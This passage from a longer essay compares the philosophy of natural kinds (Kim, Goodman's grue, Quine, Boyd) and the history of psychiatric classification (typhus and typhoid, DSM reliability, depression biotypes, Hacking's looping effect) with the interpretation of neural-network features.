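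Kim also argues that joining two genuine properties with "or" need not produce another genuine property. Without a limit of this kind, an analyst could call any unit monosemantic by inventing a single category that covers everything it responds to. "Whale or fish" and "cat face or car front" would then be no worse as categories than "sea animal".

It is still unclear how to decide which things are alike in the relevant way. Kim assumes that a mineral's microscopic structure determines and explains how it behaves, and he applies the same reasoning to the mind. If pain depends on one physical mechanism in humans and a very different one in Martians, findings about human pain may not extend to Martians, and pain may be no more a scientific kind than jade. In *Emergence Unscathed*, McClamrock rejects the conclusion that psychological kinds with several physical bases are unfit for science. A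 similar question arises for models that have one feature for pictures of a category and another for captions about it. If Kim is right, what researchers learn about one feature may not hold for the other, even though both have the same label.

### Grue and the choice of a similarity standard

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that evidence alone can't determine which things are alike. He invented the predicate "grue". Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a set date, t, or if it is blue and nobody does.

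Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but one predicts that the first emerald examined after t will be green, and the other predicts that it will be blue.

Whether a color word's definition mentions a date depends on which words are taken as basic, so the date in grue's definition is not a good reason to dismiss it. Suppose that "bleen" applies to things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as "grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise", which also mentions a date.

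Regularities described in ordinary words can also end on a particular date. Xenon was known as an inert gas until the evening of 23 March 1962, when the chemist Neil Bartlett made it react with platinum hexafluoride. Someone who had applied to xenon a predicate meaning "inert if tested before 23 March 1962, and reactive otherwise" would have predicted his result. But before the experiment, chemists had no evidence for choosing that date over any other.

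Goodman's solution favoured predicates that people had often used successfully in earlier predictions. W. V. O. Quine appealed to a sense of similarity that is older than language. In a passage quoted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he calls this sense an animal endowment, presumably a product of natural selection to the extent that it has led to successful expectations. As people mature and science develops, standards based on theory replace this immediate sense of likeness. Green emeralds look alike and have a similar chemistry, but neither appearance nor chemistry gives any reason to group green emeralds examined before t with blue ones examined later.

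Michal Hubálek (2025) quotes Quine as saying, "Relative similarity is what is objective; not natural kinds." On this view, there can be a fact about whether a dolphin is more like a tuna than like a rabbit in some respect, even if there is no fact about where the category of fish must end.

Quine's answer explains why people prefer green to grue, but it doesn't guarantee that their predictions will be correct after t. Natural selection could act only on past success, and creatures that expected emeralds to be grue would have been just as successful until t.

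Many scores for features measure how similar a set of pictures is. The pictures alone can't determine which of them are alike, so an embedding model has to supply the standard. Quine's defence of the human standard of similarity suggests assessing a model's standard by what it has helped the model to predict. The success of CLIP and DINOv2 at the tasks they were trained on is some reason to trust their similarity ratings for everyday photographs, but a much weaker reason to trust them for anatomy or ancestry.

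Feature labels can also resemble grue by accident. An analyst who saw only the top Quora questions for BERT's neuron 221 could have labelled it "song meanings". Changing the label to "song meanings on Quora and historical events in Wikipedia" would fit the later Wikipedia examples, but it would only restate the observations and give no basis for predicting what activates the neuron in novels.

A similar problem affects linear probes. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes a researcher who looks for the direction that represents basketballs, using pictures in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The direction that best separates the pictures could represent "orange" instead. More pictures of the same sort wouldn't help the researcher tell which concept it represents, but pictures of a few oranges or a white basketball would.

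### Property clusters and a test of prediction

Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds doesn't require an essence. It treats many kinds as homeostatic property clusters, which are groups of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property has to be present in every member. Tigers resemble one another because they share ancestors, breed with one another and face similar conditions, and a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. Boyd's account fits the variation among living things better than Putnam's appeal to hidden structure. It also requires a category to be more than useful, because some mechanism must explain why its properties occur together.

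The account suggests a test. If a mechanism ties many properties together, a category that people built from a few of them should help to predict the others. Let C be a category and Q a property that nobody used in forming it. Then

gain = P(Q | C) − P(Q)

where P(Q) is the proportion of the whole collection that has the property, and P(Q | C) is the proportion of the category that has it. If C has a substantial gain for many new properties, a mechanism probably connects them. If people put its members together arbitrarily, the gain should usually be close to zero.

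The earlier collection of 50 whales, 50 fish, 25 octopuses and 150 land mammals illustrates this. Suppose people defined mammals by their milk and sea animals by where they live, and later checked two other properties. All the mammals and none of the other animals have four-chambered hearts. All the whales and fish have streamlined bodies, and the octopuses and land mammals don't.

| Group | Share with four-chambered hearts | Share with streamlined bodies |
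|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Mammals | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Sea animals | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Whales and fish (the feature) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

"Mammals" is a good category for predicting hearts but a bad one for predicting body shape, and the reverse is true of the feature's own grouping. A mechanism explains each success. Mammals inherited their hearts from common ancestors, while dolphins and tuna, as Dupré notes, evolved similar shapes because both are adapted to swimming fast.

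A category with a positive gain can still be a mixture, so answering Kim's question requires a separate check of whether evidence about one part of the category carries over to the rest. Someone who had examined only the whales would correctly expect every fish to have a streamlined body, but would wrongly expect every fish to have a four-chambered heart. The feature's inputs therefore form a single kind for predicting shape, but a mixture like jade for predicting anatomy.

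The new properties have to be independent of how people or models formed the category. If an embedding model has grouped pictures by their appearance, finding that they share further details of appearance proves little. Pach and colleagues' comparison of image features with the tree of species came closer to meeting this requirement, because the tree doesn't rest on appearance alone. Analysts must also avoid searching through so many properties that one fits by luck. Grue would pass any test that ended before t, so the evidence should come from new settings as well as new samples. Categories of people are also harder to test, because people may change in response to being classified.

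Because several mechanisms can operate at once, this test may approve several taxonomies of the same things. Williams and colleagues make a related argument about networks. A biologist can treat the firing of a neuron as a single activity or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is uniquely the mechanism. They argue that feature splitting looks like a failure mainly to people who assume that a network has only one correct set of parts. They still consider some sets better than others, because a good one should support causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

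### Features that predict well but that people do not use

Freiesleben distinguishes four sorts of cue that a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes: the shapes that define them; cues that people also rely on, such as shoelaces; cues that people ignore, such as a texture typical of sweaters; and accidents of the dataset, such as the background. Neither the texture nor the background would match a human list of clothing parts. But the texture would still predict sweaters in new pictures, while the background would fail once the clothes were photographed elsewhere. In a well-known example of this failure, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow behind them.

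Adversarial examples suggest that networks use cues that people ignore. These are inputs altered slightly to make a network err, such as a picture of a panda that it classifies as a gibbon after someone adds noise too faint to see. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the cues behind such errors can be useful. They altered pictures slightly so that a network would misclassify them, then relabelled each picture with the class the network assigned to it. To a person, nearly all the new labels were wrong. But a second network trained on these pictures performed well above chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones, so it must have learned from patterns that people don't notice and that also occur in normal pictures.

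These patterns look like artefacts to people, but they predict a picture's class, and philosophers expect natural kinds to be predictive. In 2020, Cameron Buckner asked whether the patterns are reliable subjects for science or only by-products of how networks process their inputs. Freiesleben reports that Buckner thought studying predictive concepts unknown to people could shed new light on the problem of natural kinds. Florian Boge, whom Freiesleben also discusses, is more reluctant to speak of concepts. He argues that networks develop proxies, which function like a concept in some contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. But he agrees that some proxies could correspond to scientific concepts that people don't yet have.

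Ilyas and colleagues' result meets only part of the test derived from Boyd. The patterns predict the class labels of new pictures, but people chose those labels, and the network learned the patterns because they predicted them. The evidence would be stronger if the patterns also predicted a property that played no part in training. Freiesleben points to transfer learning, in which engineers reuse parts of a trained network for a different task and often get excellent results with little new data. This shows that networks learn more than accidents of one dataset. But it is evidence about the reused parts as a whole and doesn't identify which features, familiar or strange, are responsible.

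Freiesleben writes that if networks developed the same concepts as people, this would suggest that people form concepts to solve prediction problems, rather than through the innate ability to find natural kinds that he attributes to Quine. The two explanations overlap, because Quine traced the innate sense of similarity to its success in prediction. Shared concepts would also be weak evidence for the prediction explanation if people had supplied the labels or captions for training. Freiesleben suspects that people use only a small share of the useful concepts that exist.

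### What it takes for a unit to represent a human concept

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must be active on instances of the concept, and removing or changing it must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network cannot solve familiar addition problems without it. The conditions apply to combinations of units as well as single ones, so an SAE feature could meet them.

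By this standard, he finds the evidence from *Network Dissection* weak. The best examples Bau and colleagues displayed had an IoU of at most 0.30 (an F1 of about 0.46). Only about a quarter of the concepts in their dataset matched any unit in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, while 37 of its units matched "airplane". In a follow-up study, Zhou and colleagues removed units and measured how well the network still recognised each class. Performance on a class fell by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

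Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm, but the results don't establish this. If the units duplicate one another, removing one could have almost no effect because 36 others remain, while removing all of them could do severe harm. The small effects of removing single units are good evidence that no one unit carries the whole concept, but a group of units could still carry it together.

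Other experiments support his doubts about single units. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos added a term to a network's training objective that could increase or reduce how selectively units responded to particular classes. Reducing selectivity sometimes improved the network's performance, while increasing it made performance worse. A network can therefore recognise human categories well without devoting a unit to each.

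SAE features meet Freiesleben's conditions better, but to varying degrees. The Arabic feature meets both at least approximately. The S feature meets them less well, because another feature fills its role on the word "short". Freiesleben accepts that most representation is only approximate, but he doesn't say how much of a concept's role a feature must fill.

Freiesleben's definition of a human concept is much less demanding. A concept is human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it, so the set of human concepts changes as people learn. "Smartphone" was not a human concept a century ago. A human concept doesn't have to be a natural kind either, and Freiesleben allows that human concepts may be merely social conventions. A texture that only networks now use to recognise sweaters would become a human concept once someone learned to recognise it and could explain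 it to others. Until then, researchers would struggle to find it with a linear probe, because they would first have to collect examples of something they couldn't yet identify.

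## Psychiatric diagnoses and rival classifications of mental disorder

The name of a disease, like the word "jade", can cover two different things that resemble each other. In the early nineteenth century, many doctors thought typhus and typhoid were one illness, because both cause a long high fever, a rash and often delirium. Evidence other than symptoms eventually showed that they were different diseases. Psychiatrists still lack such evidence for most mental disorders, and they have argued for decades about how to judge a category without it.

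### How doctors separated typhus from typhoid

Before the twentieth century, doctors applied "typhus" to a wide range of infections, according to *A Brief History of the Major Rickettsioses in the Asia–Australia–Pacific Region*. In *Distinctive Characters of Remittent, Typhoid, and Typhus Fevers* (1846), the American physician Austin Flint listed other names for fevers, including "putrid", "jail", "nervous" and "malignant". He expected new discoveries to keep overturning such classifications until somebody understood what fever does to the body.

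William Gerhard had already found a difference inside the body between typhus and typhoid, which damages patches of lymph tissue in the small intestine. He described it in *On the Typhus Fever Which Occurred at Philadelphia* (1837), after studying a typhus epidemic that began there in March 1836. In remarks printed with *On the Continued Fevers of Great Britain*, he said others had often hinted at the distinction but nobody had drawn it clearly. The same article describes a case that made the question look harder, and concludes that pathologists needed many more facts to settle it.

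Some of Gerhard's contemporaries were unconvinced. One, replying to the *American Journal of the Medical Sciences*, respected Gerhard but questioned whether the two fevers were more than different forms of one illness. He predicted that leading pathologists would contradict each other on the question.

In December 1849, William Jenner's *On the Identity or Non-identity of Typhoid Fever* compared typhus and typhoid with smallpox, measles and scarlet fever, which had also once shared a name. Jenner had analysed a series of cases and concluded that no two diseases could differ more in their course, symptoms and lesions than typhus and typhoid. Smallpox, measles and scarlet fever also had separate causes, so he then considered the causes of the two fevers.

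By 1871, the German pathologist Rudolf Virchow regarded the state of the glands in and around the intestine as the only decisive criterion for distinguishing typhoid from typhus. According to Raushenberg's *Abstracts and Condensations from German Journals* (1871), he used it to correct a common assumption about "war typhus". The armies of Napoleon and of the Crimean War had mostly suffered from true typhus, but the fever around Metz and Paris in the Franco-Prussian War was typhoid.

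Microbiologists later found that typhoid comes from a bacterium spread in contaminated food and water, and typhus from an unrelated bacterium carried by lice. Clean water therefore prevents typhoid, while killing lice prevents typhus. Doctors had defined the old category without using the lesions or the bacteria, so both were independent evidence that it combined two diseases.

### Checklists in place of causes

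The American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which clinicians use to diagnose patients and scientists use to choose whom to study. In *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (Nautilus, 2026), a former member of the committee planning the DSM's next edition writes that Alzheimer's disease is the only psychiatric condition with scientifically valid biomarkers (measurable biological signs).

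When the APA prepared DSM-III, published in 1980, psychiatrists had conflicting theories about the causes of mental disorders and little data to choose between them. The manual therefore left causes out of most definitions and gave each disorder a checklist of criteria. Its editors hoped to improve reliability, the extent to which different judges give the same label, and left for later the question of validity, whether the label picks out something real.

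The current edition of the DSM lists nine symptoms of major depression, and a diagnosis requires at least five, including low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure (or both). *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes* reports that 227 combinations of symptoms meet this rule. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common.

The cut-off of five has little justification. In *The Future DSM*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab (2026) quotes Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, as saying that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". Aftab contrasts this with high blood pressure, where doctors also divide a continuous scale but choose the cut-off to manage the risk of heart disease.

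### The validators of Robins and Guze

In 1970, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze proposed testing diagnoses with five kinds of study: describing the symptoms, running laboratory tests, excluding patients with other disorders, following patients over time, and checking which illnesses run in their families. Psychiatrists call evidence of this kind a validator.

Robins and Guze tried the method on schizophrenia. As with typhus, evidence beyond the symptoms showed that one diagnosis covered more than one illness. Follow-up and family studies separated patients with a poor outlook from those with a good one, and Robins and Guze concluded that those with a good outlook had a different illness, not a mild form of the same one.

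Psychiatrists in this tradition had identified 14 diagnoses that they considered valid before DSM-III expanded the list to 292. In *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes*, Nassir Ghaemi and Mark Ruffalo (2026) call the other 278 invalid and say that clinical leaders invented them. Calling them invalid goes too far, because an untested diagnosis may still turn out to be valid. But the history they recount does show that the leaders of DSM-III took a risk by expecting reliable definitions to let researchers test the diagnoses and then correct them.

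The philosopher Miriam Solomon writes that psychiatrists expected this process to eventually identify a distinctive cause for each disorder. She credits fifty years of research with improving the reliability and validity of DSM categories. Ghaemi and Ruffalo see almost no progress, because the editors of DSM-IV and DSM-5 declined to make major changes. Psychiatric Times' *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists* reports reasonably consistent evidence for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder and borderline personality disorder, but not for many other diagnoses.

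The APA still uses validators to assess proposed changes to the DSM. Its guide, which *The DSM validation method and its decision points* reproduces, lists 11, including family history, biological markers, the course of the illness and response to treatment. The guide gives six of them high priority without explaining why. These priorities matter when validators support different ways of dividing patients. One division might predict which relatives fall ill, while another predicts which drug will help, much as "mammals" predicts hearts and "sea animals" predicts body shape. Ghaemi and Ruffalo would count a diagnosis as more valid the more its validators agree, but that doesn't settle which division to prefer when validators conflict.

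### How often two clinicians agree

Before publishing DSM-5 in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association tested selected diagnoses at 11 medical centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient, between a few hours and two weeks apart. They followed their normal clinical practice, without a scripted research interview. Researchers then calculated kappa, which measures how much the clinicians agreed beyond what would be expected by chance.

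Most of the kappas below come from the psychiatrist Florian Seemüller's contribution to *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* gives the figure for depression. The last column uses each kappa to calculate how often a second clinician would agree once a first had made the diagnosis, in a hypothetical clinic where each clinician gives it to 30 per cent of patients. By chance alone, the second would agree 30 per cent of the time.

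| Diagnosis | Kappa | Second clinician agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 85% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 77% |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 69% |
| Schizoaffective disorder | 0.50 | 65% |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 58% |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 50% |

The result for depression was especially awkward because DSM-5 had kept the previous edition's checklist almost unchanged. Clinicians in ordinary practice had therefore agreed poorly for years on one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry.

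A low kappa also limits what research can find. If clinicians' errors are independent of a biological measure, the correlation between that measure and one clinician's diagnosis can't exceed the square root of kappa:

highest possible correlation = √κ

For depression this is √0.28, or 0.53, compared with 0.88 for dementia. Even if depression were a single disease with a perfect blood test, the test would look mediocre when judged against one clinician's opinion. The failure to find a biomarker is therefore weaker evidence against the category than it first seems.

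Scripted interviews don't always produce consistent diagnoses. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* describes a study in which trained interviewers questioned 60 people twice, about nine days apart. Agreement between the two interviews, measured by kappa, was 0.90 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

Better agreement on the diagnoses would not have made them valid. Discover's *What Is the "Bible of Psychiatry" Supposed to Do?* gives the example of an invented literary genre. Readers could agree on which books met its definition even if the genre were useless for understanding them. Doctors in 1830 could likewise have agreed that nearly every patient with typhus or typhoid had "continued fever", even though that diagnosis combined two different diseases.

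### Starting from brain functions

Using the DSM to choose patients for research creates a problem that *MRI Insights Into Adolescent Neurocircuitry* compares to a Catch-22. Researchers want biological evidence that could replace the DSM's categories, but they judge that evidence by how well it matches those categories.

Suppose, for example, that the diagnosis of depression covers two diseases, X and Y, and a study includes 100 patients with each, along with 200 healthy people. A blood marker is present in 90 of the patients with X, 10 of those with Y and 20 of the healthy people.

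| Category | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Disease X | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The marker is a good test for X, but researchers who could check it only against the official diagnosis would find that it missed half the patients, and they might well abandon it.

The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main American funder of psychiatric research, tried to avoid this problem with the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC). The psychologist Bruce Cuthbert and his team began building it in 2009, according to Scientific American. RDoC organises research around functions such as responding to threats, seeking rewards and remembering, and encourages scientists to study each through genes, brain circuits, behaviour and people's own reports. A study of reward might include anyone who comes to a clinic, whatever their diagnosis.

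In April 2013, shortly before DSM-5 appeared, the NIMH's director, Thomas Insel, said that the institute would direct its research away from DSM categories because they lacked validity. A few days later, David Kupfer, in *Chair of DSM-5 Task Force Discusses Future of Mental Health Research* (2013), conceded that psychiatrists had been promising patients biomarkers for decades and were "still waiting." RDoC, the institute's research framework, contains no diagnoses, so it did not give clinicians a replacement for the DSM.

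### Dimensions instead of categories

Like the DSM, the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) starts from symptoms, but it groups them statistically. Its developers look for symptoms that tend to occur together, combine them into dimensions, and combine related dimensions into broader ones. "Distress" and "fear", for example, both belong to a broad "internalizing" dimension. Patients get a score on each dimension, so nobody has to decide how many symptoms are enough for a disorder.

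Aftab distinguishes HiTOP's dimensions from a count of a patient's depressive symptoms, which also produces a continuous score. HiTOP requires the symptoms within a dimension to vary together, and the dimension to be statistically distinct from its neighbours. He says that its broad dimensions are more stable than DSM categories and have stronger links to validators. They also help explain why many patients qualify for several DSM disorders at once, a common difficulty with the manual. If anxiety and depression share a dimension, a patient with both does not necessarily have two separate illnesses.

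Statistical grouping also has a weakness, because symptoms can occur together for different reasons. Fever, rash and delirium occur together in both typhus and typhoid, so an analysis of those three symptoms would probably have found one dimension of severity rather than two diseases. *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists* objects that psychiatrists increasingly rely on such patterns and less on an illness's course and genetics. HiTOP's links to outside validators are therefore better evidence for it than its statistical neatness.

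### Useful without being valid

Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky argued in 2003 that psychiatrists should stop treating validity and usefulness as the same thing. They considered a diagnosis valid if the disorder had a natural boundary, meaning either that few patients have symptoms midway between it and another disorder, or that a biological abnormality clearly sets it apart. They thought most psychiatric diagnoses had not met this standard.

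A diagnosis can still be useful, in their view, if it provides substantial information about an illness's likely course, treatments that might help or probable causes. In general medicine, for example, the cut-off for high blood pressure guides treatment even though no gap separates people just above it from those just below. Usefulness comes in degrees and depends on the setting.

The philosopher and psychologist Peter Zachar went further by proposing that psychiatric disorders are practical kinds. These categories pick out real patterns, but psychiatrists also draw the boundaries to suit the purpose of the classification. A researcher tracing inheritance and a doctor choosing a treatment may reasonably draw them in different places. The idea is close to Dupré's promiscuous realism, and it likewise doesn't make every category acceptable, since a category can fail to serve its purpose.

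Ghaemi and Ruffalo reject this separation of usefulness from validity. They compare the DSM with a dictionary, which is helpful only if its definitions are true. But Ruffalo also defends many existing diagnoses. In *Our Closing Argument in Defense of Psychiatric Diagnosis*, he and the psychiatrist Ronald Pies accept that many diagnoses have low kappas and that most lack specific biological validators. They open with Alfred Korzybski's remark that a correct map is useful because its structure resembles that of the territory.

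The disagreement is partly about what "useful" means. If a diagnosis predicts which treatment will help, it reflects something true about patients, even if it has no sharp boundary. Usefulness in Kendell and Jablensky's sense therefore already depends to some extent on the facts. But American insurers also use DSM criteria to decide what to pay for, and a diagnosis could be indispensable for that purpose without predicting anything about an illness.

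### The APA's plans for the next manual

In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association (APA) published five papers on the future of its diagnostic manual, the DSM. According to *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), clinicians would record a patient's circumstances and daily functioning, any relevant biological measures, diagnoses, and symptoms that occur across many disorders. The APA may also rename the manual the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*.

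In an example Aftab describes from the papers, a patient with prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder would have all three diagnoses on record, along with a low income, childhood abuse, an overactive amygdala (a brain region involved in fear) and general anxiety. Clinicians could also give a broad diagnosis, such as "psychosis", when they lacked the information for a specific one. The plan thus allows both broad and specific diagnoses within a single manual.

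The committee acknowledges the complaint that the DSM doesn't divide disorders where nature does. It replies, in Oquendo, Abi-Dargham and colleagues' *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (2026), that nobody yet knows where those divisions are, and that clinicians need something to work with in the meantime. The committee also worries about reification, the habit of treating provisional categories as fixed and definitive. It hopes that recording symptoms across diagnoses will discourage this, and says the APA will also need to educate people about the limits of its categories. Separately, it plans to update the manual as research advances, probably about once a year.

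A diagnosis can lose its place in the manual after its cause is found. Earlier editions included Rett syndrome, a developmental disorder, in the section on autism, but the APA removed it after geneticists discovered its genetic basis. Some American insurers then stopped paying for treatment of its psychiatric symptoms. Oquendo and colleagues warn that psychiatry could lose one disorder after another in this way. The manual would then always seem to lack biological evidence, because it would keep only the disorders that had none.

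In December 2026, the DSM Steering Committee was seeking comments on a plan to replace the existing personality disorder categories with a simplified dimensional model, according to Psychiatric News (2026). Clinicians would still be able to identify patterns of traits that resemble the old categories. According to an earlier Psychiatric News report, specialists had recommended a dimensional approach in 2013, but the APA's trustees did not accept it. The official taxonomy depended on the trustees' decision, just as the official meaning of "fish oil" had depended on New York's legislature.

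### Four types of depression in brain scans

In 2017, Andrew Drysdale, Conor Liston and colleagues reported finding four biological subtypes, or biotypes, within the diagnosis of depression. Symptoms alone couldn't identify a patient's biotype, although average symptoms differed between the groups.

They first studied scans of 220 patients with depression that had resisted treatment. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, describe the method, which has four steps:

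1. Scan each patient's brain at rest and measure how closely activity in each pair of regions rises and falls together. This produces about 35,000 measures of connectivity.
2. Keep the measures, fewer than 200, that correlate most strongly with any of 17 symptom ratings.
3. Find a weighted sum of these measures and a weighted sum of the symptoms that correlate with each other as strongly as possible. Then find a second such pair, uncorrelated with the first. This technique is called canonical correlation analysis.
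4. Place each patient on a graph using the two connectivity sums, and have a clustering program group patients who lie close together.

Steps 2 and 3 use symptoms because, as Dinga and colleagues point out, a program given only brain scans might group people by brain size, a real difference that has nothing to do with depression.

Drysdale and colleagues had two pieces of outside evidence. They assigned another 92 patients to the four biotypes using only their scans, and these groups had symptoms similar to those of the original groups. The biotypes also predicted which patients would improve after transcranial magnetic stimulation, which applies magnetic pulses to the brain. If the result held up, psychiatrists would have had a strong reason to divide the official category.

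### Whether the clusters exceeded chance

Dinga and colleagues repeated the four steps with 187 Dutch patients who had depression, an anxiety disorder or both. At first, the results looked just as impressive. The two pairs of sums had correlations of 0.99 and 0.97, and the clustering program found three groups.

They then tested how often such results would appear in data without any real structure. For the correlations, they shuffled the symptom ratings so that each scan was paired with another patient's symptoms, and repeated the whole analysis 1,999 times. For the clusters, they generated artificial patients from a single smooth distribution with no groups.

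| Result | Value | Probability of doing as well by chance |
|---|---|---|
| First correlation | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Second correlation | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Cluster separation (variance ratio) | 109 | 0.45 |
| Cluster separation (silhouette index) | 0.34 | 0.19 |

None of these results is statistically significant. The correlations were high because the analysis fitted 167 weights, for 150 connectivity measures and 17 symptoms, to only 187 patients. With 20 more variables, almost any data, including random numbers, would have produced a perfect correlation. Choosing the 150 most promising measures from over 37,000 made a good fit even easier.

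A standard significance test that ignored this selection, like the one Drysdale and colleagues used, would have given a probability below 0.0001. When Dinga and colleagues chose the weights using nine-tenths of their patients and tested them on the rest, the average correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07.

The clusters have a similar explanation. The variance ratio compares the spread between groups, B, with the spread within them, W, for n patients in k groups:

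variance ratio = [B / (k − 1)] / [W / (n − k)]

With 187 patients in three groups, a ratio of 109 means that the groups account for 54 per cent of the total spread. A clustering program always returns clusters, even from a round, featureless cloud of points. Cutting such a cloud into three equal wedges also accounts for about 54 per cent of its spread, so the patient groups were no better separated than those wedges.

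They were also unstable. Leaving out a single patient and repeating the analysis changed the weights dramatically and moved other patients around the graph.

These results don't prove that Drysdale and colleagues' biotypes were unreal. The Dutch patients were less severely ill and answered a different questionnaire, and 30 per cent were not depressed when scanned. Leaving out patients who had only an anxiety disorder led to similar conclusions, but differences between the samples could still explain part of the failure. Dinga and colleagues did not test whether the groups predicted response to magnetic stimulation. They accept that the similar symptoms among the 92 additional patients point to some real connection between scans and symptoms.

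Even if patients don't fall into four types, brain connectivity and symptoms could vary together along a continuous scale, as in HiTOP. A program would still divide that scale into groups if instructed to. Drysdale and colleagues had not tested this possibility, and Dinga and colleagues thought the original graph looked more like one continuous cloud than four clusters.

### Later searches for subtypes

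Other researchers have since divided depression in different ways. In *Identification of depression subtypes and relevant brain regions using a data-driven approach*, Tokuda, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2018) found three subtypes using brain scans, questionnaires and biological measures from 67 patients and 67 healthy people. *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes* lists studies that found two, three or four subtypes. It notes that one study, much larger than most, found two, and that its findings on how subtypes relate to symptoms differed from those of Drysdale and colleagues.

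*Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* reports three subtypes in each of two datasets, which is more encouraging, but the subtypes in one dataset might not match those in the other. A full replication of the 2017 result would need to find the same four connectivity patterns in new patients and show that they predict the same response to treatment.

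Two proposals that the APA's committee is considering are based on differences in how patients respond to treatment. One concerns the roughly 27 per cent of patients with depression who have high levels of C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation. Aftab reports that they respond better to certain other antidepressants than to SSRIs, the standard type. The other concerns a "cognitive biotype", made up of about a quarter of patients, with reduced activity in brain regions involved in cognitive control. These patients respond poorly to SSRIs but can benefit from cognitive behaviour therapy or magnetic stimulation.

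Grouping patients by C-reactive protein can be useful even without a natural boundary between the groups. The protein varies continuously, so doctors could choose a cut-off, as they do for blood pressure. The cut-off is useful if patients above it do better on one treatment and patients below it do better on another, which a trial can test by randomly assigning treatments within each group.

### Applying these standards to features

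Interpretability researchers face the same temptation to treat agreement as validity. For example, labellers could agree perfectly about Heap and colleagues' "record" feature, even though it comes from a network with random weights. Low agreement is also a problem, because even a real feature will seem to match a description poorly if two labellers often disagree about which passages fit the description.

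An SAE also returns a dictionary of features for any activity it receives, just as a clustering program returns clusters for any data. Randomised networks and partly frozen SAEs therefore serve as controls, like the shuffled symptoms and artificial patients used by Dinga and colleagues. An unfamiliar group of inputs should be added to a taxonomy only if it outperforms such a control and predicts something that wasn't used to find it. A feature with no human name could predict an effect on the model's output or a property of new inputs.

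Usefulness is a separate reason to keep a label. A company that wants to filter abusive messages may find a "toxicity" feature useful even if the model has no single variable for toxicity, just as a doctor can use a cut-off for blood pressure. But successful filtering would not establish that the feature was one of the model's own concepts.

The comparison with psychiatry is limited because researchers can experiment more precisely on a model than psychiatrists can on a patient. Gerhard could inspect his patients' intestines only after they died, and a psychiatrist can't alter one connection in a patient's brain, keep everything else the same and replay the past week. Magnetic stimulation affects a whole area of the brain, and trials have to compare different groups of people. Chanin and colleagues could remove one direction from one feature on the word "short", rerun the model on the same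 prompt and measure the difference.

Data are also far easier to collect from a network than from patients. An analysis of about 200 patients is likely to overfit. SAEs can learn from billions of samples, so overfitting is much less of a danger, but SAEs trained from different random seeds still find different features.

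## Labels that change what they label

A diagnosis can change how patients behave and how others treat them, whereas the bacteria behind typhus and typhoid stayed the same whatever doctors called the two diseases. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for cases where a classification changes the people it describes and experts then have to revise the classification. If labels influenced a model's features in a similar way, a close match between a feature and a human category might partly result from the labelling.

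### Multiple personality and the looping effect

Hacking wrote about "making up people" in 1986 and about looping in 1995. His main example was multiple personality, in which one person seems to have several identities. According to his *Rewriting the Soul* (1995), one could have listed every recorded case by name around 1970. Twenty-five years later, every sizeable town in North America had hundreds of people in treatment for dissociative disorders, the wider group that includes multiple personality.

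In *Kinds of People* (2006), a lecture that he published in 2007, Hacking describes how this happened:

1. Around 1970, a few sensational cases led some psychiatrists to start diagnosing multiple personality.
2. More and more unhappy people began to show the symptoms that their doctors expected.
3. The symptoms then became more extreme. The first patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17.
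4. Psychiatrists added this to the standard description, and therapists made a practice of drawing out further personalities.
5. Psychiatrists proposed that the cause was sexual abuse in early childhood, which patients had forgotten. Patients who knew of the theory then recovered memories that fitted it.

A name alone would not have had these effects. Hacking lists five elements that act on one another: the classification, the people, the institutions, the experts and what everybody believes about the condition. The institutions included clinics, annual conferences, weekend courses for therapists and television talk shows. In 1986 he was sure that people with multiple personalities would never have their own bars, as gay people did, but he visited one in 1991.

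Other experts could have the opposite effect. When a patient told a sceptical doctor in Ontario that she had multiple personality, the doctor asked for her health insurance card and agreed to treat only the person named on it. Hacking thought such a patient would probably turn out very differently from one whose doctor believed in the diagnosis. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to have entirely separate personalities, and patients stopped having them.

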